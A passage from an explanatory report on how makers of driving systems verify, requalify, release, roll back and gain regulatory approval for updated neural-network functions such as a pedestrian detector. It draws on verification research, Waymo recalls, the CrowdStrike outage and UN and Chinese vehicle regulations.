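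The first tools of this kind lost precision at the ReLUs. According to *SimCert* (2026), ReluDiff replaced the formula for the difference with fixed numbers there, while its successor NeuroDiff used tighter linear bounds. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and smaller versions of them, VeryDiff was faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, by a median factor of more than 300. For proofs that two networks' numerical outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other, its median speed-up was above 10 in eight of nine comparisons with other tools.

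Researchers have since put the method to other uses. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to bound how far a network departs from the original when polynomials replace its activation functions so that it can run on encrypted data. *SimCert* covers compressed networks, but its certificates hold only with a stated probability.

Other recent studies compare a single network's answers to two similar inputs, to show that small changes in the input never alter the answer much. Athavale and colleagues do this for all inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Earlier methods could handle 15 ReLUs, while theirs can handle layers of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem according to whether the difference between two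 matching neurons is positive or negative. This solved more of 817 problems, including some with traffic signs, than splitting on individual neurons did. Similar splitting might help compare two versions of a network, but neither study tested an update.

### Full and conditional equivalence

A bound on the difference in scores doesn't show which verdicts change. In the example, B's score is never more than 0.2 below A's over all possible inputs. But for a crouching person who keeps still (x₁ = 0.32, x₂ = 0), A's score is 0.02 and B's is −0.012, so B misses someone A detected. B also detects a person A missed, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.28.

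The strictest demand, full equivalence, is that both versions always give the same answer. This suits a change that should have no visible effect, such as making the code faster. But it would rule out any update that corrects mistakes, because B would have to miss everyone A missed. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for ordinary C programs. It cites research showing that 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes released for major operating systems were themselves incorrect, so fixes still need some form of checking.

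They recommend conditional equivalence, also called regression equivalence:

if the old version is right about x, the new version gives the same answer for x

The new version may differ from the old one only where the old one was wrong. For the detector, this means no negative flips anywhere in the region. The comparison can also ignore outputs that nothing else uses. In one example, a fix corrects the height of a box, but the only function that calls the corrected code reads the width, so a check limited to the width accepts the fix.

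Engineers can often specify correct behavior for a C program, such as never reading outside its own memory, but no formula exists for whether a detector's answer for a camera image matches what was in front of the car. Teuber and colleagues use the old network's confidence instead. Their property requires the new network to give the same classification wherever the old one was at least, say, 90% confident.

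This change also makes differential verification effective. Suppose B's score can be up to 0.2 lower than A's. B must then report a pedestrian whenever A's score is above 0.2, but might not if A's score is only known to be above zero. With the usual conversion, confidence = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a score of 0.2 corresponds to about 55%, so B detects everything that A detected with more confidence than that. With several categories, a confidence of δ means that the top score exceeds each of the others by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or 2.2 for 90%. VeryDiff proved this confidence-based property in 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. Tracking the difference brought no benefit for plain equality of classifications.

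Confidence is an imperfect substitute for correctness. Version A may be very confident that a poster of a person is a pedestrian, and B would then have to repeat the mistake. A may also correctly detect a barely visible child with only 52% confidence, and B could miss that child without violating the property. The maker can lower the confidence threshold to protect more of A's correct answers, but that makes the proof harder and preserves more of A's mistakes.

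### Training that keeps proved properties

Developers can retrain a network in a way that preserves the properties already proved for it. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) attach a certificate to the old network for each proved property. Each certificate contains a range for every neuron. They use the certificates in three steps.

First, they generate a few inputs from the region of each property, label them with the old network's answers and add them to the training data. Second, they add a penalty to the training error when a neuron leaves its range. Neither step guarantees anything, so finally they check whether the certificates still hold and try to prove any broken property again. If that fails, they adjust biases to bring the neurons back into range. For a neuron with weights w, inputs x and permitted range from l to u, any bias b will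 do that satisfies

l − min(w·x) ≤ b ≤ u − max(w·x)

Sometimes no such bias exists. The method then widens the ranges as far as the property allows and tries again.

| Networks | Neurons | Proved properties | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept by certified retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 310 each | 42 | 37 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | 864–944 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Small colour photographs | 3,827–4,582 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
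| Predicting income from census data | 139 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The digit and photograph classifiers learned five categories first and the other five later, without the old training data. This test is harsh, which partly explains why ordinary retraining lost everything. Adding generated examples was enough to preserve almost all the properties, and only one ACAS Xu network needed its biases adjusted. In the worked example for ACAS Xu, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

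Each of the 50 properties for images covers one picture and tiny changes to it, up to 0.01 per pixel for the digits and 0.001 for the photographs. A retrained classifier can keep all of them and still get worse on other images. A carmaker could use the method to protect its list of critical images during retraining, but would still need sampling to find regressions outside that list.

### Can a proof guarantee an update?

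One obstacle is size, since SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters and the networks in most of these experiments are far smaller. But the size that verifiers can handle depends heavily on the property being proved. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can prove robustness to small input changes for networks with more than a million neurons. Proving a property for one image and those close to it is much easier than proving it for every possible image, because most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout a small region, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for them.

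The maker also has more time than a car has, because it needs to complete a proof only once per release and can use large computers, as long as the proof is ready before the update. Faster verifiers will therefore widen the choice of properties to prove, but they will not solve the problem of how to state those properties.

Engineers can't specify "detect every pedestrian" as a region of pixel values, because a rule that defined exactly which images contain a pedestrian would already be a perfect detector. The regions they can specify are small changes to known images, and these correspond poorly to what changes on a road. In their tests on colour photographs, Ugare and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 2/255, which is less than 1% of the brightness range. A pedestrian who takes one step can change many pixels by far more, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting image.

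Supporters of formal methods have several answers to this. Comparing B with A requires no definition of a pedestrian, because the old network, A, serves as the specification, but B then inherits A's mistakes. Wei and Liu suggest proving robustness around the image the camera is currently recording, which avoids having to predict what the car will encounter. This shows only that the answer is stable, so B passes even if it misses a child, as long as it still misses the child when the image changes slightly.

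The most convincing approach is to choose functions whose inputs have a clear meaning. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, including the distance and speed of another aircraft, and engineers can write a rule that it must never advise "no conflict" when those numbers fall within specified ranges. In a car, similar rules could apply to a learned function that decides how hard to brake given the distance and speed of a detected pedestrian. The proof would assume that the detector had found the pedestrian.

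Even a correct proof may not hold on the device, because most verifiers treat parameters and inputs as exact real numbers, while computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, so two chips or software libraries can give different outputs for the same parameters and image. Research that Manino and colleagues cite shows that these differences can be large enough to invalidate proofs.

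A safety margin is the simplest protection against rounding errors. In the three-neuron example, version B's score is at least 0.1, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are about a millionth of that or less. For a large network, the maker would have to calculate how much error can build up and require a margin larger than that. Properties that hold by less than the margin would then no longer count as proved.

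The alternative is to verify the actual code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, gave a wrong one in 3%, and reached no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released, but progress has been slower since then.

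Code-level proofs would also have to cover the version of the network that runs in the car, which the maker may have compressed to fit the ECU. They would not have prevented Tesla's false braking in October 2021, because the fault was in the communication between two chips, and a proof about a network holds only if its calculations run as intended.

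## Requalifying and releasing an update

Tests and proofs show how version B behaves as a detector. Before the cars can brake on its output, the maker must also requalify the whole changed system, which means renewing the case that it is fit for service. Regression testing supplies part of the evidence. Engineers rerun the tests that version A passed and look for anything B gets wrong, but this can't show whether those tests are still sufficient. Suppose B does so well in poor light that the maker wants to allow automatic braking on unlit country roads. B might pass every old test, although none of them includes headlight glare around a bend or a person walking along a road without a pavement. The maker would still have to look for new hazards, write new requirements and collect new recordings.

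### Which evidence a change affects

SMIRK's safety case contains 34 items of evidence, and a production car's would contain many more. To avoid renewing all of it for each release, makers use change-impact analysis. They list what has changed, trace which parts of the system depend on it, and mark the evidence that no longer holds. In ordinary software, engineers can often start from the changed lines of code. But retraining can change nearly every number in a parameter file, so engineers learn little from comparing the old file with the new one. They have to start from the function's output and trace it to every part of the system that uses it.

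Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 involved a dependency of this kind. The company told NHTSA that its cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo did not say whether the change included new learned parameters, but new parameters could have had the same effect. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement.

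Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York want to make impact analysis more systematic for learned functions. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, they address the problem that current practice requires a complete new safety case after any retraining. Their earlier method, AMLAS, has six stages for building such a case: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. With transfer assurance, engineers would keep some parts of the case and redo the others. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a trained network fixed and retrain only some layers.

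Engineers first build monitors to check the assumptions in the original safety case. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, they add a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, they assess how the change affects the safety case. Restricting where the system operates may be enough. If not, they retrain the model using a method that limits how much evidence they have to renew, and repeat only the affected stages.

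One branch of the carmaker's safety case might support the claim that the car detects pedestrians in poor light early enough to brake. The table shows what happens to that branch when B replaces A.

| Evidence for version A | Effect of the change to version B |
|---|---|
| Required detection distance, calculated from speed and braking | Still valid, because the speed limit and brakes are the same |
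| Test showing that the camera gives usable images in poor light | Still valid, because the camera is the same |
| Check of the labels on the original training images | Still valid for those images |
| Argument that the training data cover poor light | Needs extending to the new images |
| Miss rate on the test set | Needs measuring again |
| Test of the network that rejects images unlike the training data | Needs repeating, because the training data have changed |
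| Choice of confidence threshold for braking | Needs reviewing, because B's confidence values may be higher or lower |
| Response time on the ECU | Needs measuring again |

The rejection network is easy to overlook because nobody has changed it. Unless the maker updates it too, it may reject the images that B has learned to handle, and the car will still not brake.

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* proposes a tool for finding such connections. Engineers tag the parts of a safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula. A query then lists the evidence that a change has made invalid. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency brake for a factory vehicle. For the carmaker, a search for everything that depends on the training data would find the rejection network only if someone had tagged it as dependent on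 that data.

All the evidence that survives in the table concerns things outside the new parameter file. Picardi and colleagues suggest that engineers may also be able to skip new assurance work on frozen portions of a network. The *ContinualDrive* experiment gives reason for caution, because the planner that collapsed had kept all its original parameters frozen. Evidence about a frozen layer can therefore remain true after an update has invalidated evidence about the network's output. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly renewing the assurance case for a model trained in increments. For now, transfer assurance can save a maker from repeating work on requirements and old data, but it does not justify skipping a behavioural test.

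### Automated checks and human judgement

Most behavioural tests are easy to repeat because a machine can run them unattended. A server can run the test suites on each new candidate, compare it with version A on the same recordings and list the flips. It can also load the file onto a real ECU and record response time and memory use. An ECU running at SMIRK's minimum rate of ten images a second would need about an hour to process the 35,500 images from the earlier sampling calculation.

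Response time is worth measuring even when only the parameters have changed. The network performs the same number of multiplications as before, but many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each person and then delete the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. If B proposes more boxes in a crowded street, it might miss the 100-millisecond deadline there while meeting it elsewhere.

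Other steps need human judgement. A machine can count 2,000 images taken in poor light, but people have to decide whether they include enough rain, dark clothing and reflections from wet roads. They also have to consider whether the update creates hazards that no existing test covers. For instance, if B reacts to pedestrians much earlier than A, the vehicle may brake suddenly for people who are still on the pavement, creating a hazard for drivers behind.

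In the running example, B narrowly failed the non-inferiority test in good light, where the margin was 0.5 percentage points. The maker could collect more images for a more precise estimate, retrain B, or keep A for good light and use B only in the dark. It should not raise the margin to 0.6 after seeing the result, because a margin that rises whenever an update exceeds it gives no protection. Someone also has to review each remaining flip to separate labelling errors from failures that should block the release, such as a missed child.

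### Changes after the tests

The network that runs in the car often differs slightly from the one developers trained. To fit the network onto an ECU, developers may compress it by storing each parameter with fewer digits or removing parameters that seem to matter little. A compiler then turns the network into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge layers or add numbers in a different order.

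Small changes of this kind can flip an answer. The toy detector with the mixed weights from earlier (w₁ = 1.6, w₂ = 1.4 and b = −1.5) gives a score of 0.05 for a person standing almost still (x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.08), so it finds the person. If compression rounds every parameter to the nearest half, both weights become 1.5, the score falls to −0.03, and the detector misses the person. Real compression is much finer, but a real network has millions of parameters and many inputs close to its thresholds.

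Compression often rounds the intermediate results as well, in a way that depends on sample data. Engineers run sample images through the network to find the largest value each layer produces, then divide the range from zero to that value into, say, 127 steps. If the largest value in the samples is 6, the steps are about 0.05 wide and the compressed network cuts any larger value down to 6. Samples taken only in daylight may not contain the high values that oncoming headlights produce at night. Version B could then lose some of its improvement in the dark, although its developers had tested it thoroughly before compression.

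The maker can treat the conversion as a separate update by comparing the converted network with the original on the same images, inspecting the flips, and running the final tests with the converted file on the ECU. It should also record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that it can later confirm that it is signing the file it tested. The maker should repeat these checks when the compiler version changes, even if nobody has retrained the network.

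### Contracts between components

Two German groups have developed ways to check whether an updated component still fits the rest of the vehicle. Both use contracts, which state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A cruise control, for example, might guarantee that acceleration stays within certain limits as long as the radar supplies valid data.

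Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022), in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates*, tested this approach on an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. Their product line had 48 variants, with different sensors and software options. After an update, their tools identify which contracts have changed and check whether these still add up to what the larger system promises. They tried three updates:

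| Update | Contracts changed? | Contract checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct excessive acceleration and braking | No | 0 | – |
| Limit the set speed to 120 km/h | Yes | 10 | 12.81 s |
| Avoid frequent switching between throttle and brake | Yes | 16 | 17.14 s |

Checking every contract in every variant would have taken about 37 minutes. Guissouma and colleagues also tested the updated functions in a simulator, where a monitor compared their behaviour with the contracts. In the test of the first update, the old controller requested acceleration outside the permitted range of −3.5 to 2 m/s², although the car's speed looked almost the same before and after the correction.

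The cruise control used conventional control rules and had no learned parts, which matters greatly for the first row. Version B of the pedestrian detector is also a correction that leaves the contracts unchanged, so it too would need no contract checks. Yet retraining may have changed its answer to any image. The method can show that B's output still fits the brake logic, but not that B still finds the people A found. Guissouma and colleagues note that their contracts cover only specified safety properties, so each update still needs ordinary tests. They also simulate a model, generate code from it, and then modify that code slightly to fit the vehicle's software, so the installed version can differ from the tested one. They accept that some tests must take place on hardware and in physical vehicles.

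The German Aerospace Center (DLR) concentrates on timing and computing resources. *Safeguarding Over-the-Air-Updates* (Grüttner, Schlender and colleagues) describes a "virtual integration test" in which a supplier delivers a new component with a contract stating how quickly it responds and what resources it needs. The test checks this contract against those of the surrounding components. DLR's *Modular online update and upgrades for safety-criticality systems* adds a second check in the vehicle, based on its actual configuration and condition. Once the update is running, monitors check for breaches of the contracts, and the vehicle reports rare events to the manufacturer.

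A single time limit doesn't describe normal behaviour well, because software takes longer on some inputs than on others. Grüttner and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of measured times with the one in the specification. For the carmaker, such a monitor could reveal that B has become slower in crowded streets, even if it rarely misses a deadline. The monitor would not detect a missed pedestrian, because it checks only how long B takes to answer.

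### Is a parameter file code or data?

Makers often have a lighter process for data than for program code, and a parameter file contains only numbers. The aviation standard DO-178C allows some separation between the two, but not because it regards data as less important. A parameter data item has the same criticality level as the software that uses it. The applicant may verify it separately from the code only under four conditions:

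- The code handles every parameter file that has the permitted structure and values correctly.
- The code is robust against files that break those rules.
- The applicant can verify all of the code's behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The records allow people to manage the file and the code separately.

If any of these conditions isn't met, the applicant has to verify the code and the file together. A carmaker could probably meet most of them for a pedestrian detector. The code performs the same arithmetic with any weights, and it can reject a file that is too short or contains an invalid number. But nobody can verify all the behaviour that 7.5 million weights produce. By this standard, the carmaker would have to test version B together with the code that runs it, much as it would test new software.

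On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new content file to Windows computers that used its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The failure is a good test of the idea that updating data is less risky than updating code, because the file contained no program code and no learned function. It listed patterns of suspicious activity, which code already on each computer compared with activity there. The definition of these patterns had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier files accepted anything in the last field. The new file required a particular value there, so the code tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist. Because the code ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

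CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company released new versions of its code in stages but sent content files like this one to all its customers at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them and noticed the fault before sending the file to the rest.

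Under DO-178C's conditions, CrowdStrike could not have treated the file separately, because the code failed on a file that matched its definition. A new set of weights is less likely to crash a device than this file was, since the code uses every weight the same way each time. But a faulty detector is harder to notice than the CrowdStrike fault, which was obvious within minutes. A car that has become worse at detecting wheelchair users may drive normally for months. This is a reason to test parameter files at least as carefully as code.

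### Shadow running

In shadow running, version B processes live camera images while version A continues to control the car. The car records cases where the two versions disagree, and the maker labels a sample of them. This tests B on roads and in weather that the test set may not include, without giving B control of the brakes.

If A and B disagreed on 2.3% of images in traffic, as they did in the test set, each car would record about 830 disagreements per hour at ten images a second. Many would be consecutive images of the same person, so the car should group them before uploading a random selection. The car records nothing when A and B both miss a pedestrian, because they agree.

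Shadow running, like replaying recordings, can't show how other drivers would react to B's braking. It also requires the ECU to run two detectors at once. Guissouma and colleagues propose running the versions in separate virtual machines, with set limits on processor time and memory, so that the one under test can't slow down the one in control. B's measured response times may then differ from those it will have alone. If the ECU lacks the capacity for both, B could process only every fifth image, though the maker would learn less about brief mistakes.

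### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, B controls the brakes in a small part of the fleet before the rest receives it. The maker needs to decide in advance what would make it stop the release. Otherwise, engineers who want to finish may find an innocent explanation for each incident.

Suppose cars running A brake needlessly once every 100,000 kilometres, and each car drives 30 kilometres a day. The maker gives B to 1,000 cars for a week and then to 10,000 cars for another week. It halts the rollout if the number of needless braking events reaches a limit that an unchanged rate would reach only about 2% of the time.

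| Cars | Distance in a week | Expected stops at the old rate | Limit | Chance of stopping if B doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210,000 km | 2.1 | 6 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 million km | 21 | 31 | 97% |

The first stage would almost certainly reveal a tenfold increase but would usually miss a doubling. Extending it helps only if the cars also encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. Tesla's limited release of October 2021 exposed its standby fault within a day, because parked cars often go into standby and wake up. Waymo's school bus fault took longer to appear. The release dates from August 20, Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident was on September 22. Presumably fewer cars were running the release before mid-September, and few of them met a stopped school bus in circumstances that would trigger the fault.

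Needless braking leaves a record, but when a detector misses a pedestrian and nothing happens, the car may have no sign that anyone was there. Stopping rules therefore protect better against false alarms than against misses. A maker can compensate by running the old version, A, in shadow in the first cars that get the new version, B. If A detects somebody whom B has missed, the car records a possible negative flip. The car could also brake on A's detections during the first stage, though it would then keep A's false alarms.

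### Rollback

If something goes wrong, the maker can return the cars to version A, as long as A still works with everything else on board. If the maker lowered the confidence threshold for braking when it installed B, it must also restore the old threshold. If it has since updated the camera software, nobody has tested A with the new images. To be able to roll back quickly, the maker should test the return to A before releasing B and avoid changing other components until the release is complete.

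Guissouma and colleagues keep the old version ready in its own virtual machine, so the vehicle can switch back quickly after an error. In their prototype, a full installation required a restart, during which the vehicle was unusable. The test file was only 173 kilobytes. SMIRK's 30 megabytes of parameters would take longer to download and distribute, but the restart would take the same time.

The part of the device that performs the rollback must not depend on the part that failed. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they started and couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The device also needs a way to distinguish the maker's rollback from an attacker's attempt to install an old version with known faults.

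Even a successful rollback again endangers the pedestrians whom A misses in poor light. If B has begun to brake needlessly on fast roads, the maker has to weigh that danger against the old one. The maker can also keep B and restrict the function, for example by disabling automatic braking above a certain speed. Guissouma and colleagues likewise allow a vehicle to switch to reduced functionality instead of returning to an earlier version.

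### Waymo's recalls

Rollback only helps if an update caused the fault. Waymo's recalls are a good test of whether a maker can tell if one did, because the company owns its cars and knows which software each one runs. The earliest recall in the table, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), followed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Systems covered |
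|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software before the release of November 7, 2024 |
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software from the release of August 20, 2025 until that of November 5 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Systems before operational changes on April 20, 2026 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Systems produced from March 17, 2022 to May 19, 2026 |
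| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |
| November 2026 | Misjudging manual traffic control | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

The school bus fault is the only one for which Waymo identified a release that introduced the problem. In the May 2025 recall, it named only the release that fixed the fault. The dates in the June 2026 recall go back more than four years, which suggests that the cars had never handled freeway closures reliably. If so, Waymo had no good earlier version to restore, and it restricted freeway driving instead.

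For the school buses, Waymo could in principle have restored the software from before August 20, but it would have lost the other changes made since then. It corrected the new version instead. Its Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on October 30, and the last car received it on November 17, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the fix before releasing it in stages. The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

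The freeway closures show how hard it can be to tell when a remedy is good enough. After the incidents in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures, but more cars entered closed lanes in May. The June update was meant to improve recognition and to make the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, four days before the last car received the update.

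The incidents resumed in October, and another update on November 6 did not stop them. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy as of November 30. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. The recall over manual traffic control went more smoothly. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before the officer was briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

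The freeway incidents tend to come in clusters. Five of the six in April happened on one day, all seven in May on another, and the three after the November 6 update on a third. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Three entries on one day may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than three, and a stopping rule that treats them as independent could halt a good update because of a single unusual road layout. But a shared fault can also put many cars in danger at once. A maker could count the closures where incidents occurred to judge whether an update has made the fleet worse, and use the number of cars involved to decide how urgently to restrict it.

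Waymo left NHTSA's separate field for the cause of a defect blank in both its school bus filing and its June 2026 filing on freeway closures. It explained the cause elsewhere on the school bus form, but in the June filing it described what the cars did wrong without saying whether any update had made them worse at handling closures.

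## When an update needs new official approval

Even when the carmaker is satisfied with version B, it may need official permission to release the update. Whether it does depends on where the cars are and what the local rules count as a change. Regulators also differ on whether they will approve changes before the maker has made them, who judges the evidence, and how an inspector can tell which version a device contains.

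### Cars under the UN rules

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker can't sell a new model until an authority has approved it. Individual systems have their own UN regulations, such as Regulation 79 for steering and Regulation 152 for emergency braking in cars. The authority examines documents and a representative vehicle, and every later car of that type has to match what it approved. An update after sale can make a car differ from the approved type, and UN Regulation 156 sets out what the maker must do about it.

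Regulation 156 mainly regulates the maker's procedures. The maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes by which it identifies, tests, documents and protects its updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it audits these processes and interviews the people involved, which it doesn't do under conventional vehicle regulations. A certificate lasts at most three years. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 7, 2026, it has also applied to every new complete vehicle whose maker updates type-approved characteristics after registration.

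For each update, the maker decides whether it might affect an approved system. According to ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), an Indian test centre's guide to India's version of the rules, a maker that is only fixing bugs can release the update without contacting the authority, as long as the process is secure and the maker documents the changes. If the update may affect an approved system's compliance, the maker has to ask for an extension of the approval or for a new one.

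The maker therefore judges first whether an update needs new approval, and often nobody else reviews that decision. Version B helps to trigger the brakes, so it is part of the system approved under Regulation 152. That regulation's pedestrian tests use a child-sized dummy crossing the road in daylight. The carmaker could repeat them with B, pass, and conclude that the car still complies. But of the 8,000 images in good light, B got 70 wrong that A had got right, and a few runs on a track would be unlikely to reveal that. The tests also don't measure the improvement in poor light, which is the reason for the update. B could be classed as a minor change even though it affects which people the car brakes for.

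The regulation identifies installed software by its RXSWIN, a number in which X stands for the number of a UN regulation. The software relevant to a steering approval, for example, has an RX79SWIN. One number covers the relevant software in every ECU that contributes to the system. A maker that doesn't store these numbers in the car has to declare the software versions to the authority instead. According to Lexploria, a legal database with a copy of the regulation, inspectors must then be able to read the versions through the car's diagnostic port.

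The RXSWIN identifies an approval more than a file. In the original version of the regulation, the carmaker has to change the number only if an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. If the carmaker decides that B needs neither, cars with A and cars with B will show the same number. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the carmaker's register, which lists the software versions covered by each RXSWIN and data for checking their integrity, such as hashes.

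WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules, has since revised the provisions on these numbers. It adopted the changes, called the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. According to a paper on interpreting the new series, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, every approval the maker assesses during an update needs an RXSWIN, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. The paper also proposes ending the duty to renew the declaration of software versions after every change.

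Governments are writing matching clauses into the regulations for individual systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* describes a 2026 proposal to amend thirteen regulations, including those for steering and emergency braking. It would let a maker get separate approvals for the software in cars already on the road and the software in new cars, for instance after the rules for new cars have become stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that the international carmakers' association, OICA, doubts that clauses in every regulation add much and has warned of circular references to Regulation 156.

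### When retraining makes a new version

Regulation 156 doesn't single out learned functions, so WP.29 has discussed separately how to treat them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports an early debate in GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles. OICA's expert agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before the maker deploys it. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, added that such software would have to be frozen and tested first.

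In June 2024 WP.29 adopted guidance on AI in vehicles. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommends that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. This is difficult to apply to version B. B still performs emergency braking for pedestrians, so a regulator who looks only at the list of functions would see no modification. But B's verdict differs from A's on 2.3% of the test images, which a regulator might consider a significant modification. The guidance isn't binding. Its drafters first planned a resolution, then chose a weaker title to reflect how immature the subject was.

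A 2026 working text from WP.29's group on AI is clearer about retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the text rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems, in line with the technical case for frozen versions. It also treats a retrained system as a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before the maker deploys it under Regulation 156. This would prevent a carmaker from treating B as the same software with different parameters. But if the carmaker may do the new assessment itself, B could still reach the road without any authority checking it.

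The text is a draft, and some governments are not rushing to make such ideas law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 Canada's representative urged experts not to consider regulation of AI in vehicles mature enough.

### Automated driving and Regulation 185

The rules above cover cars with a human driver as well as automated ones. For systems that do all the driving, WP.29 adopted a new regulation, draft Regulation 185, on June 24, 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). It is not yet in force because member countries of the treaty behind the UN regulations can still object. The depositary notification (United Nations, 2026) is dated July 30, 2026, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into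 force on the day it counts as adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which doesn't fit this procedure. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is meant for countries outside the UN approval system, such as the United States and China.

Regulation 185 depends less on pass/fail tests than older vehicle regulations do. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management system, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

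After a change, the maker has to notify the authority that approved the vehicle type, as under other UN vehicle regulations, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The safety case should make that decision more demanding than repeating a track test. If a retrained model undermines one of the arguments in the safety case, the approval loses part of its basis, even if the car still passes every test. The maker's safety management system has to cover the whole life of the product, including changes. The authority can also discover from reports from the road that an update went wrong.

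End-to-end systems, a new kind of design in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions, make it hard to limit a reassessment to part of the system. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider these systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns, including that it is hard to see how such a model decides and to find the causes of accidents. When components are separate, a maker can at least argue that a new pedestrian detector does not affect route planning, but retraining an end-to-end model could change all of the car's driving.

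### China's filing and permit rules

China has a mandatory standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires an update management system and an assessment of each update's effects. The English text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024) defines software as data and commands, so the standard covers a parameter file. The maker must keep records of every update for at least ten years after it stops producing the model.

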